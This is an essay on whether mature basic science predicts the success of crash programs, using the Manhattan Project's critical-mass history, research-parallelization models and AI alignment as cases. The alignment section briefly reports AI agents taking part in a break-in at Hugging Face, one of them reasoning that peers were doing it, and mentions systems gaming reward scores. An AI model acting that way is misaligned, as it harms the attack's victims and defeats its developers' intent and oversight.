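# Does settled science at the start predict whether a crash research program succeeds?

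## The claim and the terms it uses

A crash program is a research effort with far more money and people than usual, aimed at a set goal by a deadline. The best known is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It started in 1942 and had produced two working types of weapon three years later, according to Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. The Apollo program began in 1961 and landed people on the Moon in 1969. Other large efforts have run much longer and achieved less. President Nixon's "war on cancer" began in 1971, and there is still no general cure. Physicists have tried since the early 1950s to generate power from nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, but no fusion power plant exists. According to *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), a survey by the European Union's fusion body, Fusion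 for Energy, no device yet combines high fusion performance with the duration, repeatability and supporting technology needed for practical electricity generation.

A common explanation for why the bomb and the Moon landing succeeded, and the cancer and fusion programs did not, is that only the first two started with their basic science settled. The microbiologists Casadevall and Fang made this argument in *Moonshot Science* (2016), after the Obama administration called for a "moonshot" (a bold public effort at something that looks impossible) to cure cancer. They wrote that success requires "a sufficient understanding of the basic science", so that a program can concentrate on engineering a solution. On their account, the bomb rested on a theory of nuclear fission that physicists had understood since the late 1930s, and Apollo on Newton's mechanics and German missile work of the 1940s. They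 also cite two successes in biology. AIDS researchers found the virus in 1983, two years after the first cases, and had a drug by 1987, because earlier generations had spent decades studying retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. The Human Genome Project began with the knowledge that DNA carries heredity and with several ways of sequencing it. Their example of failure is Nixon's cancer program, and they wrote that cancer biology had "perhaps" caught up by 2016.

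The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar makes a narrower argument, about the bomb alone, in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project to the Manhattan Project*. He argues that physicists had the essentials of the theory by the summer of 1942, and that most of the remaining work was engineering and chemistry, such as separating uranium isotopes in enormous factories, machining explosive charges, and managing industrial contractors. He draws on the historian Alex Wellerstein for spending figures. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, puts around 80 percent of the $2 billion cost at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which produced the plutonium and enriched uranium, and only 4 percent at Los Alamos, the main scientific laboratory.

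Jogalekar also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, a little loosely, as if his remark covered the whole project. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a 1976 memoir, Feynman recalled that science stopped during the war except for a little at Los Alamos, "and that was not much science; it was mostly engineering." The original wording helps Jogalekar's case more, since Los Alamos was where one would expect to find the science. But this is one participant's memory three decades later, and Feynman joined as a graduate student who, as he says himself, made no big decisions. The spending figures also have a weakness, because cheap research can decide whether an expensive factory was worth building. Jogalekar himself, in his Scientific American essay, describes implosion, the method that set off the plutonium bomb, as completely novel at the time.

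Casadevall and Fang's word "sufficient" is a bigger problem. If it means whatever understanding a project turned out to need, the claim is true by definition. In their AIDS example, a reader could argue that the science was ready in 1981 because retrovirology existed, or that it was not because nobody knew what caused the disease. Judging whether a program succeeded is no easier. Wellerstein thinks it may be unfair to call the war on cancer a failure, given how many cancers doctors can now treat, and Casadevall and Fang point to falling death rates for breast, lung, colorectal and several other cancers.

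### Terms that someone could apply on the first day

A fair test needs definitions that do not depend on how the program ended.

- *Crash program*: a research effort with far more money and people than usual, aimed at a set goal by a deadline. Example: the Manhattan Project, with about 125,000 workers at its peak in June 1944.
- *Underlying science*: the facts and laws that determine whether anyone can reach the goal, and by what route. Example: the fact that enough uranium-235, packed closely enough, will explode.
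- *Mature science*: underlying science good enough to predict, before building, whether a design will work and roughly what it will need. Example: Newton's laws, which let engineers calculate a path to the Moon before any rocket had flown it.
- *Tool maturity*: whether instruments and production methods can do the job at the needed scale and cost. Example: in 1942 physicists knew which uranium isotope they wanted, but industry had no plant that could separate it in bulk.
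- *Engineering problem*: a problem whose remaining steps people can list, divide among teams and test. Example: reading the human genome once sequencing methods exist.
- *Scientific problem*: a problem whose solution waits on a discovery that nobody can yet schedule. Example: finding the cause of AIDS in 1981.

A crash program is narrower than what scientists call big science. *Controlled anarchy*, an article on large biology projects, uses that term for government-funded research with a clearly stated objective and large teams working together over several years. Such a project can run at a steady pace, but a crash program involves a surge of resources and a deadline.

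Whether some cases support the claim depends on where one draws the line between science and tools. The physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could separate enough uranium without turning the entire United States into a factory. His doubt was about industry, not the theory of fission. If production methods count as part of the science, the Manhattan Project began with immature science and is evidence against the claim it usually illustrates. Even if they don't count, the bomb does not perfectly fit the definition of mature science, which requires a rough prediction of what the design will need. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, guessed that the project would cost $400 million. It cost five times that, though most of the money went to production and the overrun may reflect immature tools more than any gap in physics.

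Most programs contain both engineering problems and scientific ones. Brain mapping, as Jogalekar describes it, is an example of a program in which the scientific problems dominate. He argues that it should be compared to the nuclear physics of the 1930s, which small groups of researchers worked out without a central plan, and that building the bomb became possible only afterwards.

### Necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful

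"Settled science explains success" can mean at least three things, and different evidence would refute each. Let *p* be the share of crash programs starting with mature science that reach their goal, and *q* the same share for those starting with immature science.

| Version | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Mature science is necessary | *q* = 0 | One clear success that began with immature science |
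| Mature science is sufficient, given enough money and staff | *p* = 1 | One well-funded program that had mature science and still failed |
| Mature science raises the odds | *p* > *q* | Similar success rates in both groups, across many comparable programs |

In the usual account, the atomic bomb and Apollo programs had mature science and succeeded, while the cancer and fusion programs lacked it and fell short. These examples are consistent with all three versions of the claim. Distinguishing the versions would require a program that succeeded with immature science or one that failed with mature science, and none of the famous examples are usually described that way.

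Proponents shift between versions of the claim, sometimes on the same page. Casadevall and Fang write that a moonshot "requires" basic understanding, which makes it a necessary condition, so a single counterexample would refute the claim. A few paragraphs later they call understanding "one major difference" between successes and failures, which allows for many exceptions. Martin and Halina more carefully call a crash program in a field with unknown principles "a much riskier investment", which is a claim about odds. For the bomb, they list several conditions that all had to hold at once: the state of the science, a clear and focused problem, a rare concentration of experts, nearly unlimited funds, and fear of a Nazi bomb. If they are right, mature science was necessary for the bomb but far from sufficient.

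Few people defend in print the claim that settled science is sufficient for a crash program to succeed. People rely on it in budget requests, when they promise a result by a certain year on the grounds that the science is known and only effort is missing. American scientists argued over a claim of this kind from 1969 to 1971, before the war on cancer was funded.

The version about odds is the most plausible of the three and also the hardest to test. No single program can refute it, and even a real gap between *p* and *q* could mislead, because the conditions on Martin and Halina's list tend to occur together. Goals are easier to state clearly where the science is good, and governments may give more money to projects that already look feasible. A fair comparison would have to match programs on those points and judge their science from records made before anyone knew the result. The size of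 the gap also matters. If mature science raised the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent (invented figures), a government with an urgent goal would have little reason to wait for it.

The claim also does not imply that a program with immature science wastes its money, since the program can miss its own goal and still supply the mature science that another program needs. Casadevall and Fang favored the Obama cancer program despite their doubts about a cure. They credit earlier cancer spending with the speed of progress against HIV, and note that the first AIDS drug was a compound chemists first made in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment.

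### AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including where nobody can check. The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behavior line by line. In training, software repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs score well on some measure. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) likens the process to growing a living thing rather than assembling a weapon.

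One widespread training method has people compare answers and then rewards the system for the kind they prefer. The reward is a score that stands in for what people want, and a system can raise its score without doing more of what they want. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites experiments in which optimizing such a score at first improved performance on a more trustworthy measure, but optimizing it harder made that performance worse. Generalization, the way a trained system behaves in situations unlike its training, is a separate difficulty because a system can act competently in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal.

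In 2026, for example, AI agents from OpenAI took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described the episode as a "misalignment incident". The agents had enough information about what their developers wanted. Großmann recounts that one agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" and recommended continuing.

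An AI system can be aligned in this sense even if its operator's intentions are bad. *Intent alignment without moral alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes getting an AI system to try to do what its operator intends from working out what people ought to intend. Intent alignment is also hard to confirm. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh (2026) explains that tests can expose failures but cannot prove that no serious ones remain, and that researchers have no comprehensive way to guarantee that an advanced system will behave as intended in unfamiliar situations.

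### What depends on the answer

Several writers have called for a crash program on AI safety. The Salon essay proposes a "San Francisco Project" more ambitious than the Manhattan Project. *A+AI* (2024), a paper on threats from AI and their remedies, envisages thousands or even tens of thousands of researchers. The blog post *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* takes the view that effort is the missing ingredient: too few people work on alignment, and it is solvable "if we get our act together". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual work.)

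If the science behind alignment is mature, these proposals make sense. Planners could list the remaining steps, hire a team for each, and expect to achieve safety by a deadline, given enough money and staff. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy has already put $336 million into safety research focused on alignment.

If the science is immature, extra staff may have little useful work to do. How many people can usefully work at once depends on a problem's surface area, meaning how far it can be divided. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that alignment may take many years of serial research, in which each step needs the result of the one before, and that trial and error is not an option where a failure could mean extinction. In that case time may matter more than money, and the useful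 policy would be to delay the most dangerous systems while research catches up. *A+AI* quotes a related objection, that ten thousand researchers would have "ten thousand different ideas" of what AI safety means. It replies that the objection is not fatal, but that the project should start relatively small. That is sensible, but a project that starts small lacks much of what makes a program a crash program.

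Time and money can be combined. Delay achieves little unless somebody uses it for research, and money can pay for basic science as well as engineering. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest combining the two. Governments would define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks, and companies that cross one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. They are not certain that the benefits of such pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

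Nobody can yet tell from the state of alignment research which policy is right. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus on how hard alignment is, and cites the AI company Anthropic, whose range of possible difficulty runs from very easy to impossible. The paper therefore recommends that any centralized project to build AGI measure the difficulty early, track progress against clear indicators, and be ready to halt development if alignment is falling behind.

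People also disagree about whether "solving alignment" is a single task. *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026) questions the assumptions that alignment is all-or-nothing, mainly technical, achievable, and clear enough to measure, and warns that they may push society to build AI faster than is responsible. A government that expects a safety program to deliver on schedule has less reason to slow AI development. Großmann goes further and argues that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, because human values conflict and change, and because no general procedure can certify a complex system across open-ended conditions. He accepts, however, that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Parts of alignment could therefore be engineering problems even if a general guarantee is impossible.

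## Why money might speed engineering more than discovery

Extra research money mostly pays for more people and equipment, so it saves time only where they can usefully work at the same time as those already there. The usual theoretical argument is that this is possible in engineering but not in discovery.

### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how to tell when artificial general intelligence is within reach of a Manhattan-style project. Their answer rests on "surface area", a term from a field guide for alignment researchers. When the surface area is small, progress may depend on a few leading thinkers, no matter how many other researchers a program hires. They use "runway" for the period when basic research has enlarged the surface area enough that massive funding could achieve the goal within several years.

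The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of American GDP at their peak. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent a hundred times that share, 40 percent, on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet broken the problem into parts such as isotope separation, metallurgy and explosive lenses (charges shaped to focus a blast inward), so nobody would have known what to spend the money on. This thought experiment is reasonable because scientists did not discover nuclear fission until the end of 1938. But it leaves open whether the money would have brought that discovery forward by a year or two, which matters more than the date of the bomb to the general claim that money might speed engineering more than discovery.

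Levin and Maas define the runway partly by whether a huge project would succeed, so it has the same weakness as Casadevall and Fang's "sufficient" understanding. They try to fix this by listing signs an observer could check beforehand, such as whether a bottleneck has several possible solutions and how quickly tests give results. In 2020 they thought AI had most likely not reached its runway.

### Dividing the work

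A simple formula shows what surface area does to a schedule. Let *S* be the years of serial work, *P* the years one team would need for all the work that others could share, and *R* the program's resources as a multiple of that one team. Then

time = *S* + *P*/*R*

A program with 1 serial year and 9 parallel years of work takes one team ten years. Ten teams can finish it in 1 + 9/10 = 1.9 years. A program with 8 serial years and 2 parallel years also takes one team ten years, but ten teams still need 8 + 2/10 = 8.2 years. If both programs pay all ten teams until the end, the first pays for 19 team-years and the second for 82, compared with 10 for a single team.

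Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to research and concludes that if 10 percent of scientific labor is insight that has to happen in sequence, extra labor can speed science up by at most about tenfold. That limit depends entirely on the 10 percent figure, which is an assumption.

Real programs probably speed up less than the formula predicts, because researchers have to keep up with one another's results. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a community in which people must learn the latest result before they can add to it. Just after an advance, only one researcher knows the latest result. Others learn it one by one, and the next advance comes when someone who already knows it acts again. A larger community does more catching up between advances, so its speed grows only with the square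 root of its size. Ten times as many researchers make advances about 3.2 times as fast. If the 9 parallel years above followed that rule, the program would take about 3.8 years instead of 1.9. The paper also cites Chu and Evans, who found slower progress per researcher in larger fields, even among equally mature ones. Crowding may therefore slow a program whether or not its science is settled.

The share of the work that can be divided among more people is not fixed either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a growing workforce might take the most divisible tasks first, until new staff have almost nothing useful to do and progress is limited by experiments that must run in sequence. Better tools can make more of the work divisible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026)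 gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. The length of the serial part therefore depends on tools as well as theory, and a program can spend money to shorten it.

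### Discovery as a search

In the formula, discovery takes a fixed number of years. But discovery can also be a search in which nobody knows which attempt will succeed, and more attempts help. Suppose one team has a 5 percent chance each year of making a discovery that a program needs. Its average wait is 1/0.05 = 20 years. With ten independent teams, the chance that all of them fail in a given year is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the average wait is about 1/0.40 = 2.5 years. Ten teams working for 2.5 years use 25 team-years, against 20 for the single team, so the program gets its discovery eight times sooner for a quarter more money.

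*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) collects cases in which organizations worked this way. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. DuPont made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon, and took five further. In 1942 American officials backed five methods of producing material for the atomic bomb, and opinion about which was most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

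In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended that the US Air Force try several approaches in parallel when it sought a large technical advance, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. In a later example of Nelson's, which Scherer reworks, each prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and has a 40 percent chance of revealing a design that is quick and cheap to complete. Building two prototypes at once, rather than one, cuts the expected time from 58 months to 50.8. It also cuts the expected total cost from $90 million to $88 million, because the Air Force is less likely to end up with an expensive design. Scherer points out that testing up to three prototypes one after another would be cheaper still, at $80.4 million, but would take 65.7 months.

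Scherer also finds that a funder should support more approaches when each has a lower chance of success, provided the prize is large enough. This counts against the advice to hold back money until the science is settled. But sometimes the funder should increase the number of projects gradually rather than all at once. Scherer calculated the cheapest way to reach a 95 percent chance of at least one success over six periods when each project has a 5 percent chance. The funder would start with 6 projects and gradually raise the number to 17, stopping after the first success.

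All these gains shrink if the teams tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that every team shares an assumption that makes success impossible, and that otherwise each has the same 5 percent yearly chance as before. The table shows the chance that at least one team succeeds within ten years.

| | 1 team | 10 teams | 1,000 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams succeed or fail independently | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
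| Even chance that all share a fatal assumption | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Beyond ten teams, more money buys almost nothing unless it pays for someone who rejects the assumption. Uranium research in the 1930s came close to this situation. Enrico Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934, and for the next four years most scientists who studied the products mistook them for elements heavier than uranium, when the atoms were splitting. A bigger budget in 1935 might have paid for a chemist who doubted that interpretation, or only for more laboratories that accepted it.

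Competition can make the problem worse. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model (*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, 1987), rival teams choose projects that are too similar. Society gains from a second project mainly when the first one fails, but a rival also gains by beating a project that would have succeeded anyway, so it has less reason to try something different. The director of a crash program could correct this by assigning teams to different approaches, but could also impose a mistaken assumption on all of them. Variety may matter more than talent here. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein.

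Researchers also need to be able to tell when they have succeeded. Edison could see whether a filament glowed and how long it lasted. If ten teams produce ten theories and nobody can tell which is right, paying for ten more teams will not help much.

### Rules for technological fixes

Nelson returned to the question half a century later with Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society. Their December 2008 *Nature* article, "Three rules for technological fixes", compares vaccination with the teaching of reading. According to Arizona State University's summary, *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, vaccines work reliably even in a badly run health system, while no method of teaching reading has stayed dominant, and there is little compelling evidence of improvement even over a century.

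Sarewitz and Nelson draw from this three conditions under which research is likely to solve a social problem quickly. The technology should do most of what is needed to solve the problem, as a vaccine does. People should be able to judge its effects by criteria that few dispute. And research is most likely to be decisive when it improves an existing standardized technical core, meaning a device or procedure that works in much the same way wherever people use it. When a program does not meet these conditions, Sarewitz advises describing it as a source of fundamental knowledge, with success possible only in the long term and a significant chance of failure.

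The rule about a technical core matters most for crash programs, and it is closer to a requirement for tool maturity than for settled science. Sarewitz and Nelson trace the first vaccine, more than two centuries ago, to "empiricism guided by folk wisdom" rather than basic research. *The uneven evolution of human know how*, a related set of slides, lists vaccines among effective technologies with a shallow scientific base. If this is right, a field can be ready for large sums while its theory is still poor, as long as it has something that works and that people can improve.

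Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no body of theory behind him and no standard device to improve, and his first results were partly luck. The paper proposes using the rules to screen out unpromising routes, then funding several of the remaining ones in parallel.

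The rules can mislead even when used only as a screen. According to a blog summary of *Three rules for technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson applied the rules to climate change and preferred research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Solar power has since become far cheaper and air capture remains tiny, though governments and companies also put much more money into solar.

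### Serial research in alignment

*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) applies the distinction between serial and parallel work to AI alignment. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in five-year pieces at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help, so the job takes at least 25 years even if all four run at once. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers who bring it two years closer would make success impossible, even if their work completes all 900 of the parallel person-years.

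Soares invented these figures to illustrate the point, and nobody has measured the real ones. He expects a long serial part because of the history of mathematics and physics. He argues that fields often build on subtly flawed concepts until a new generation learns enough from the old framework to replace it, and he thinks alignment may need several rounds of this. By contrast, many people can work in parallel on observing how existing AI systems behave.

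A commenter on the post objected that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can go much faster in wartime. Another replied that this choice was no coincidence, because nobody yet knows how to align an advanced AI even in principle, though the field could use an enormous number of engineers once somebody had worked that out. The two disagree more about how far alignment research has come than about how research works.

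Soares has also complained that talented newcomers to alignment start their own lines of research instead of speeding up existing ones. This wastes talent if the task is to divide up a known list of steps, but if the task is a search, each new line is another chance of success. However, if every line needs 25 years of study before anyone can tell whether it works, funding ten of them makes success more likely but no sooner.

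### Building before understanding

A more basic objection to waiting for settled science is that engineering often comes before theory. Thomas Savery patented a commercial steam pump in 1698. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824, and thermodynamics took shape as a science only around 1850. Inventors had some science to start from, including experiments on air pressure, but for more than a century they improved their engines mainly by trial and error.

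The steam engine is good evidence that a technology can succeed without mature science, but weaker evidence about crash programs, because nobody was working to a deadline. Seventy-one years passed between Savery's patent and the steam-powered vehicle Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769, and the history does not show how much a rich government could have shortened that time.

Trial and error also requires failures that people can survive and learn from. Cugnot's steam vehicle had no brakes, since earlier steam machines had never needed them, and he reportedly drove it into a wall. The steam engine is a common comparison in alignment because Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, used it on a chart of how hard alignment might be. A critic of the comparison imagines an engineer in 1765 who must build a steam vehicle and will die if the design is wrong. That engineer could study decades of steam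 pumps and still forget the brakes. Similarly, alignment methods that work on weak AI systems might fail on one that can outthink its developers, who could lose control of it before they could correct the mistake.

Some readers of the chart answer that it concerns only the total effort required, not whether the first attempt must succeed. Others argue that developers will train many smaller systems before a larger one of similar design, much as inventors built pumps before vehicles, and can learn from failures while they are still minor. Trial and error could then work for alignment, but only if the dangerous faults of the strongest systems appear first in weaker ones, where developers can find them and survive.

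## What was known when the Manhattan Project began

The wartime documents only partly support the usual view of the atomic bomb as a case in which physicists finished the theory before engineers started building. How well they support it depends on which date counts as the start of the project.

The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command in September, according to Physics Today's *Revisiting the Los Alamos Primer*. Nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's group produced the first on 2 December 1942 at the University of Chicago, in a stack of uranium and graphite called Chicago Pile-1. On 16 December Vannevar Bush sent President Roosevelt his $400 million estimate, and Roosevelt approved the full program before the end of the month.

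Those four months made a large difference to plutonium, an artificial element that forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. Making it by the kilogram was still theoretical in August, but by December a working reactor had shown how to do it. The reactor helped the uranium bomb much less, because it ran on slow neutrons and a bomb needs a chain reaction driven by fast ones. December is the better starting date for a crash program because that is when the large funding came. That date also favors the "settled science" account, so gaps in knowledge that remained then are stronger evidence against it.

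### The principle of the bomb

Physicists had studied fission for four years when the Manhattan Project began. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found its products in Berlin at the end of 1938, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that uranium atoms were splitting. In 1939 Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published a theory of fission. They attributed fission by slow neutrons to uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and predicted that the common isotope, uranium-238, would split only when a neutron hit it with enough energy. Mark Chadwick's *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) describes the experiments that confirmed both claims, one at Columbia University in 1940 and the other at the University of Wisconsin by April 1943.

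A chain reaction also requires each fission to release more than one neutron on average. Values from 1939 and 1940 ranged from 2.2 to 3.5, which looked like enough, but neutrons can escape or be absorbed by atoms that do not split. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the official history of 1945, lists three urgent questions from the early summer of 1940: whether a chain reaction would run under any circumstances, whether uranium-235 could be separated on a large scale, and whether industry could supply other materials pure enough. The physicist Arthur Compton chaired a review for the National Academy of Sciences, and his *Report of the Uranium Committee* of May 1941 still described military uses as resting on "the expectation" of a chain reaction.

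In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), Frisch and Peierls considered a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, a case earlier writers had overlooked. They argued that fast neutrons would split the uranium-235 so quickly that much of the energy would be released before the lump blew itself apart. They admitted that they had no experimental data on how uranium-235 behaves with fast neutrons, and relied on "rather simple theoretical arguments".

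The Frisch-Peierls memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, which concluded in the summer of 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. In November, Compton's committee at the National Academy of Sciences (1941) called the explosion "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be" in a new report. Physicists at Berkeley had also discovered plutonium in December 1940 and shown in 1941 that slow neutrons split it more readily than uranium-235.

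By the end of 1941, physicists had good reason to think that a large enough lump of uranium-235 would explode, but they did not yet know how large it had to be.

### Critical mass

A neutron inside a lump of uranium-235 may split a nucleus or escape through the surface. In a small lump, most neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Volume grows faster than surface area, so at some size fission produces as many neutrons as the lump loses. The mass of a sphere of that size is the critical mass. Planners needed this number because it determined how much material the factories had to make.

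Serber (1943), in *The Los Alamos Primer*, explained the calculation to newly arrived scientists in lectures during the first two weeks of April 1943. In the simplest theory,

critical radius = 1.81 × √(*L* × *F* / (*n* − 1))

Here *F* is the average distance a neutron travels before it causes a fission, *L* is roughly the average distance between collisions that turn it off course, and *n* is the number of neutrons that each fission releases. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, listed the inputs at a conference that same month. They imply that *F* was about 13.7 centimeters and *L* about 5.1 centimeters, and he took *n* as 2.2. So

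critical radius = 1.81 × √(5.1 × 13.7 / 1.2) ≈ 13.8 centimeters

A uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 210 kilograms, which the physicists rounded to 200. The simple theory is accurate only for a sphere much wider than the distance a neutron travels between collisions, but this one is only about five times as wide. A more exact theory reduced the estimate to 60 kilograms.

When Chadwick put Oppenheimer's inputs into the correction formula of the time, he got 77 kilograms, not Oppenheimer's 60. He wonders whether Oppenheimer, who was known for careless arithmetic, made a mistake. But Serber's lectures also gave 60, so that figure may come from a fuller calculation that the formula only approximates.

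The inputs were a bigger problem than the theory. The physicists had measured *L* in uranium-238 instead of uranium-235, and *n* with slow neutrons instead of fast ones. With modern inputs, the 1943 formula gives 55 kilograms, about 20 percent above the true value of 46.

### How far the estimates moved

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Peierls published a formula for critical size in 1939 but put no numbers into it because physicists knew the nuclear quantities only roughly. The table shows the results of calculations that did use numbers. Most of the figures come from Chadwick's review, and they are for a bare sphere unless the table notes a shield.

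| Date | Who made the estimate | Uranium-235 needed (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee | 9 most likely, 43 at worst |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100, inside a shield that reflects neutrons |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Oppenheimer | 5 |
| March 1943 | Richard Tolman | 15 to 45 |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer and Serber | 60 |
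| October 1943 | Hans Bethe | 83 |
| Spring 1945 | Los Alamos, calculated from better data | 66, give or take 14 |
| 1945 | Los Alamos, from experiments on enriched uranium | 51, give or take 2.5 |
| Today | Computer calculation | 46 |

Frisch and Peierls's estimate was too low by a factor of more than 70, mainly because they used too large a value for the fission cross section, on which the distance *F* depends. The cross section is the effective size of the target that a nucleus presents to a neutron, measured in barns. They assumed 10 barns, and the best modern value is about 1.2. Historians of physics disagree about how serious this error was. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the analysis fundamentally sound despite the low estimate. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) objects that the two men ignored neutron scattering, which physicists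 already knew to be large, and invented a cross section twenty times the measured one. Both judgments are reasonable, since the first concerns the argument and the second the inputs. But mature science, as defined earlier, has to predict roughly what a design will need, and that depends on the inputs as much as the argument.

British physicists found the error within months. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, noticed that 10 barns was far above the American measurement. Frisch himself measured about 2.3 barns at Birmingham later in 1940. Physicists therefore knew enough to catch a large mistake even without pure uranium-235 to test.

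Precise values took much longer to establish. In November 1941 the Academy's committee could not tell whether the cross section was nearer 3 barns or 0.5, because it did not know which isotope had produced the fissions seen in natural uranium. The two values implied critical masses of about 26 and 720 kilograms for a bare sphere. In Scientific American, Jogalekar dates the essentials of the theory to the summer of 1942, when Oppenheimer led a study group at Berkeley. On 1 November 1942 Oppenheimer wrote to Peierls that the cross section was 2 barns, with an uncertainty of 0.5. The modern value lies outside that range, so he understated the uncertainty.

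The April 1943 estimate of the critical mass was fairly close, partly by luck. Oppenheimer used a cross section that was too high, which made the critical mass look smaller, and a number of neutrons per fission that was too low, which made it look larger. Chadwick calculates that the data of the time were consistent with a critical mass anywhere from 27 to 270 kilograms.

The Academy's committee thought this uncertainty didn't matter, since a larger bomb would also do more damage. That was a fair argument that a bomb was possible, but a poor guide for anyone who had to build the factories. When Fermi lowered his figure for neutrons per fission from 2.2 to 2.0 in the autumn of 1943, Oppenheimer told Groves that the bomb would need 40 percent more material. Later measurements showed that Fermi should have raised the figure instead. By August 1945 the project had enriched enough uranium for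 only one bomb, so a critical mass several times larger would probably have prevented the uranium bomb from being used in the war.

### Questions still open in December 1942

When the project began, nobody had measured how many neutrons a plutonium nucleus releases when it splits. Physicists assumed it released about as many as uranium-235. A Los Alamos group measured the number in the summer of 1943, in the laboratory's first nuclear physics experiment. With 142 micrograms of plutonium, they got 2.64, give or take 0.2, which was more than they had assumed. By then, builders were already working on the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State.

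The neutrons also had to come out almost immediately, or a bomb could blow itself apart before much of its fuel had split. In July 1944, Robert Wilson's group at Los Alamos reported finding no neutrons delayed by more than five billionths of a second, apart from the small, long-delayed fraction physicists already knew about.

The project needed kilograms of plutonium metal in precise shapes, but chemists knew almost nothing about plutonium as a material. By 1942 they had purified about two micrograms of its oxide, and even in 1943 they could only guess at many of its chemical and metallurgical properties.

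Isotope separation depended mostly on equipment. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through a porous barrier, and the lighter isotope passes slightly faster. In 1941, the National Academy of Sciences committee called this method and the centrifuge "definitely adequate", although both were only approaching a practical test. The project began building its huge diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1943, before manufacturers could make a satisfactory barrier in quantity. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, switched to a different barrier in January 1944.

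The Academy's committee had advised finishing some of this work before spending large sums. It wanted trial separation units built and enough uranium-235 separated to measure its cross section and its spontaneous fission (splitting without a neutron to trigger it). It also wanted engineers to start on the separation plants in the meantime, so that plans would be ready when the physicists had better numbers.

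Much of the research at Los Alamos went into finding those numbers. Scientists shipped in four accelerators from universities and had them running by July 1943. The uncertainty in the fission cross section fell from 25–50 percent at the start to 5–10 percent in 1945. Feynman remembered the laboratory's work as mostly engineering, but Wilson, who led its nuclear physics research from 1944, recalled a constant fear that "some unpredicted or overlooked mechanism" in the physics could undermine the whole effort. They may both have been accurately remembering different parts of the laboratory.

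### Two surprises

In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford started up, lost power within hours and shut down. Physicists traced the fault to xenon-135, a product of fission that absorbs neutrons far more strongly than they had expected. DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had added about 500 fuel channels to the 1,500 that the physicists had asked for, and filling the spare channels with uranium overcame the effect.

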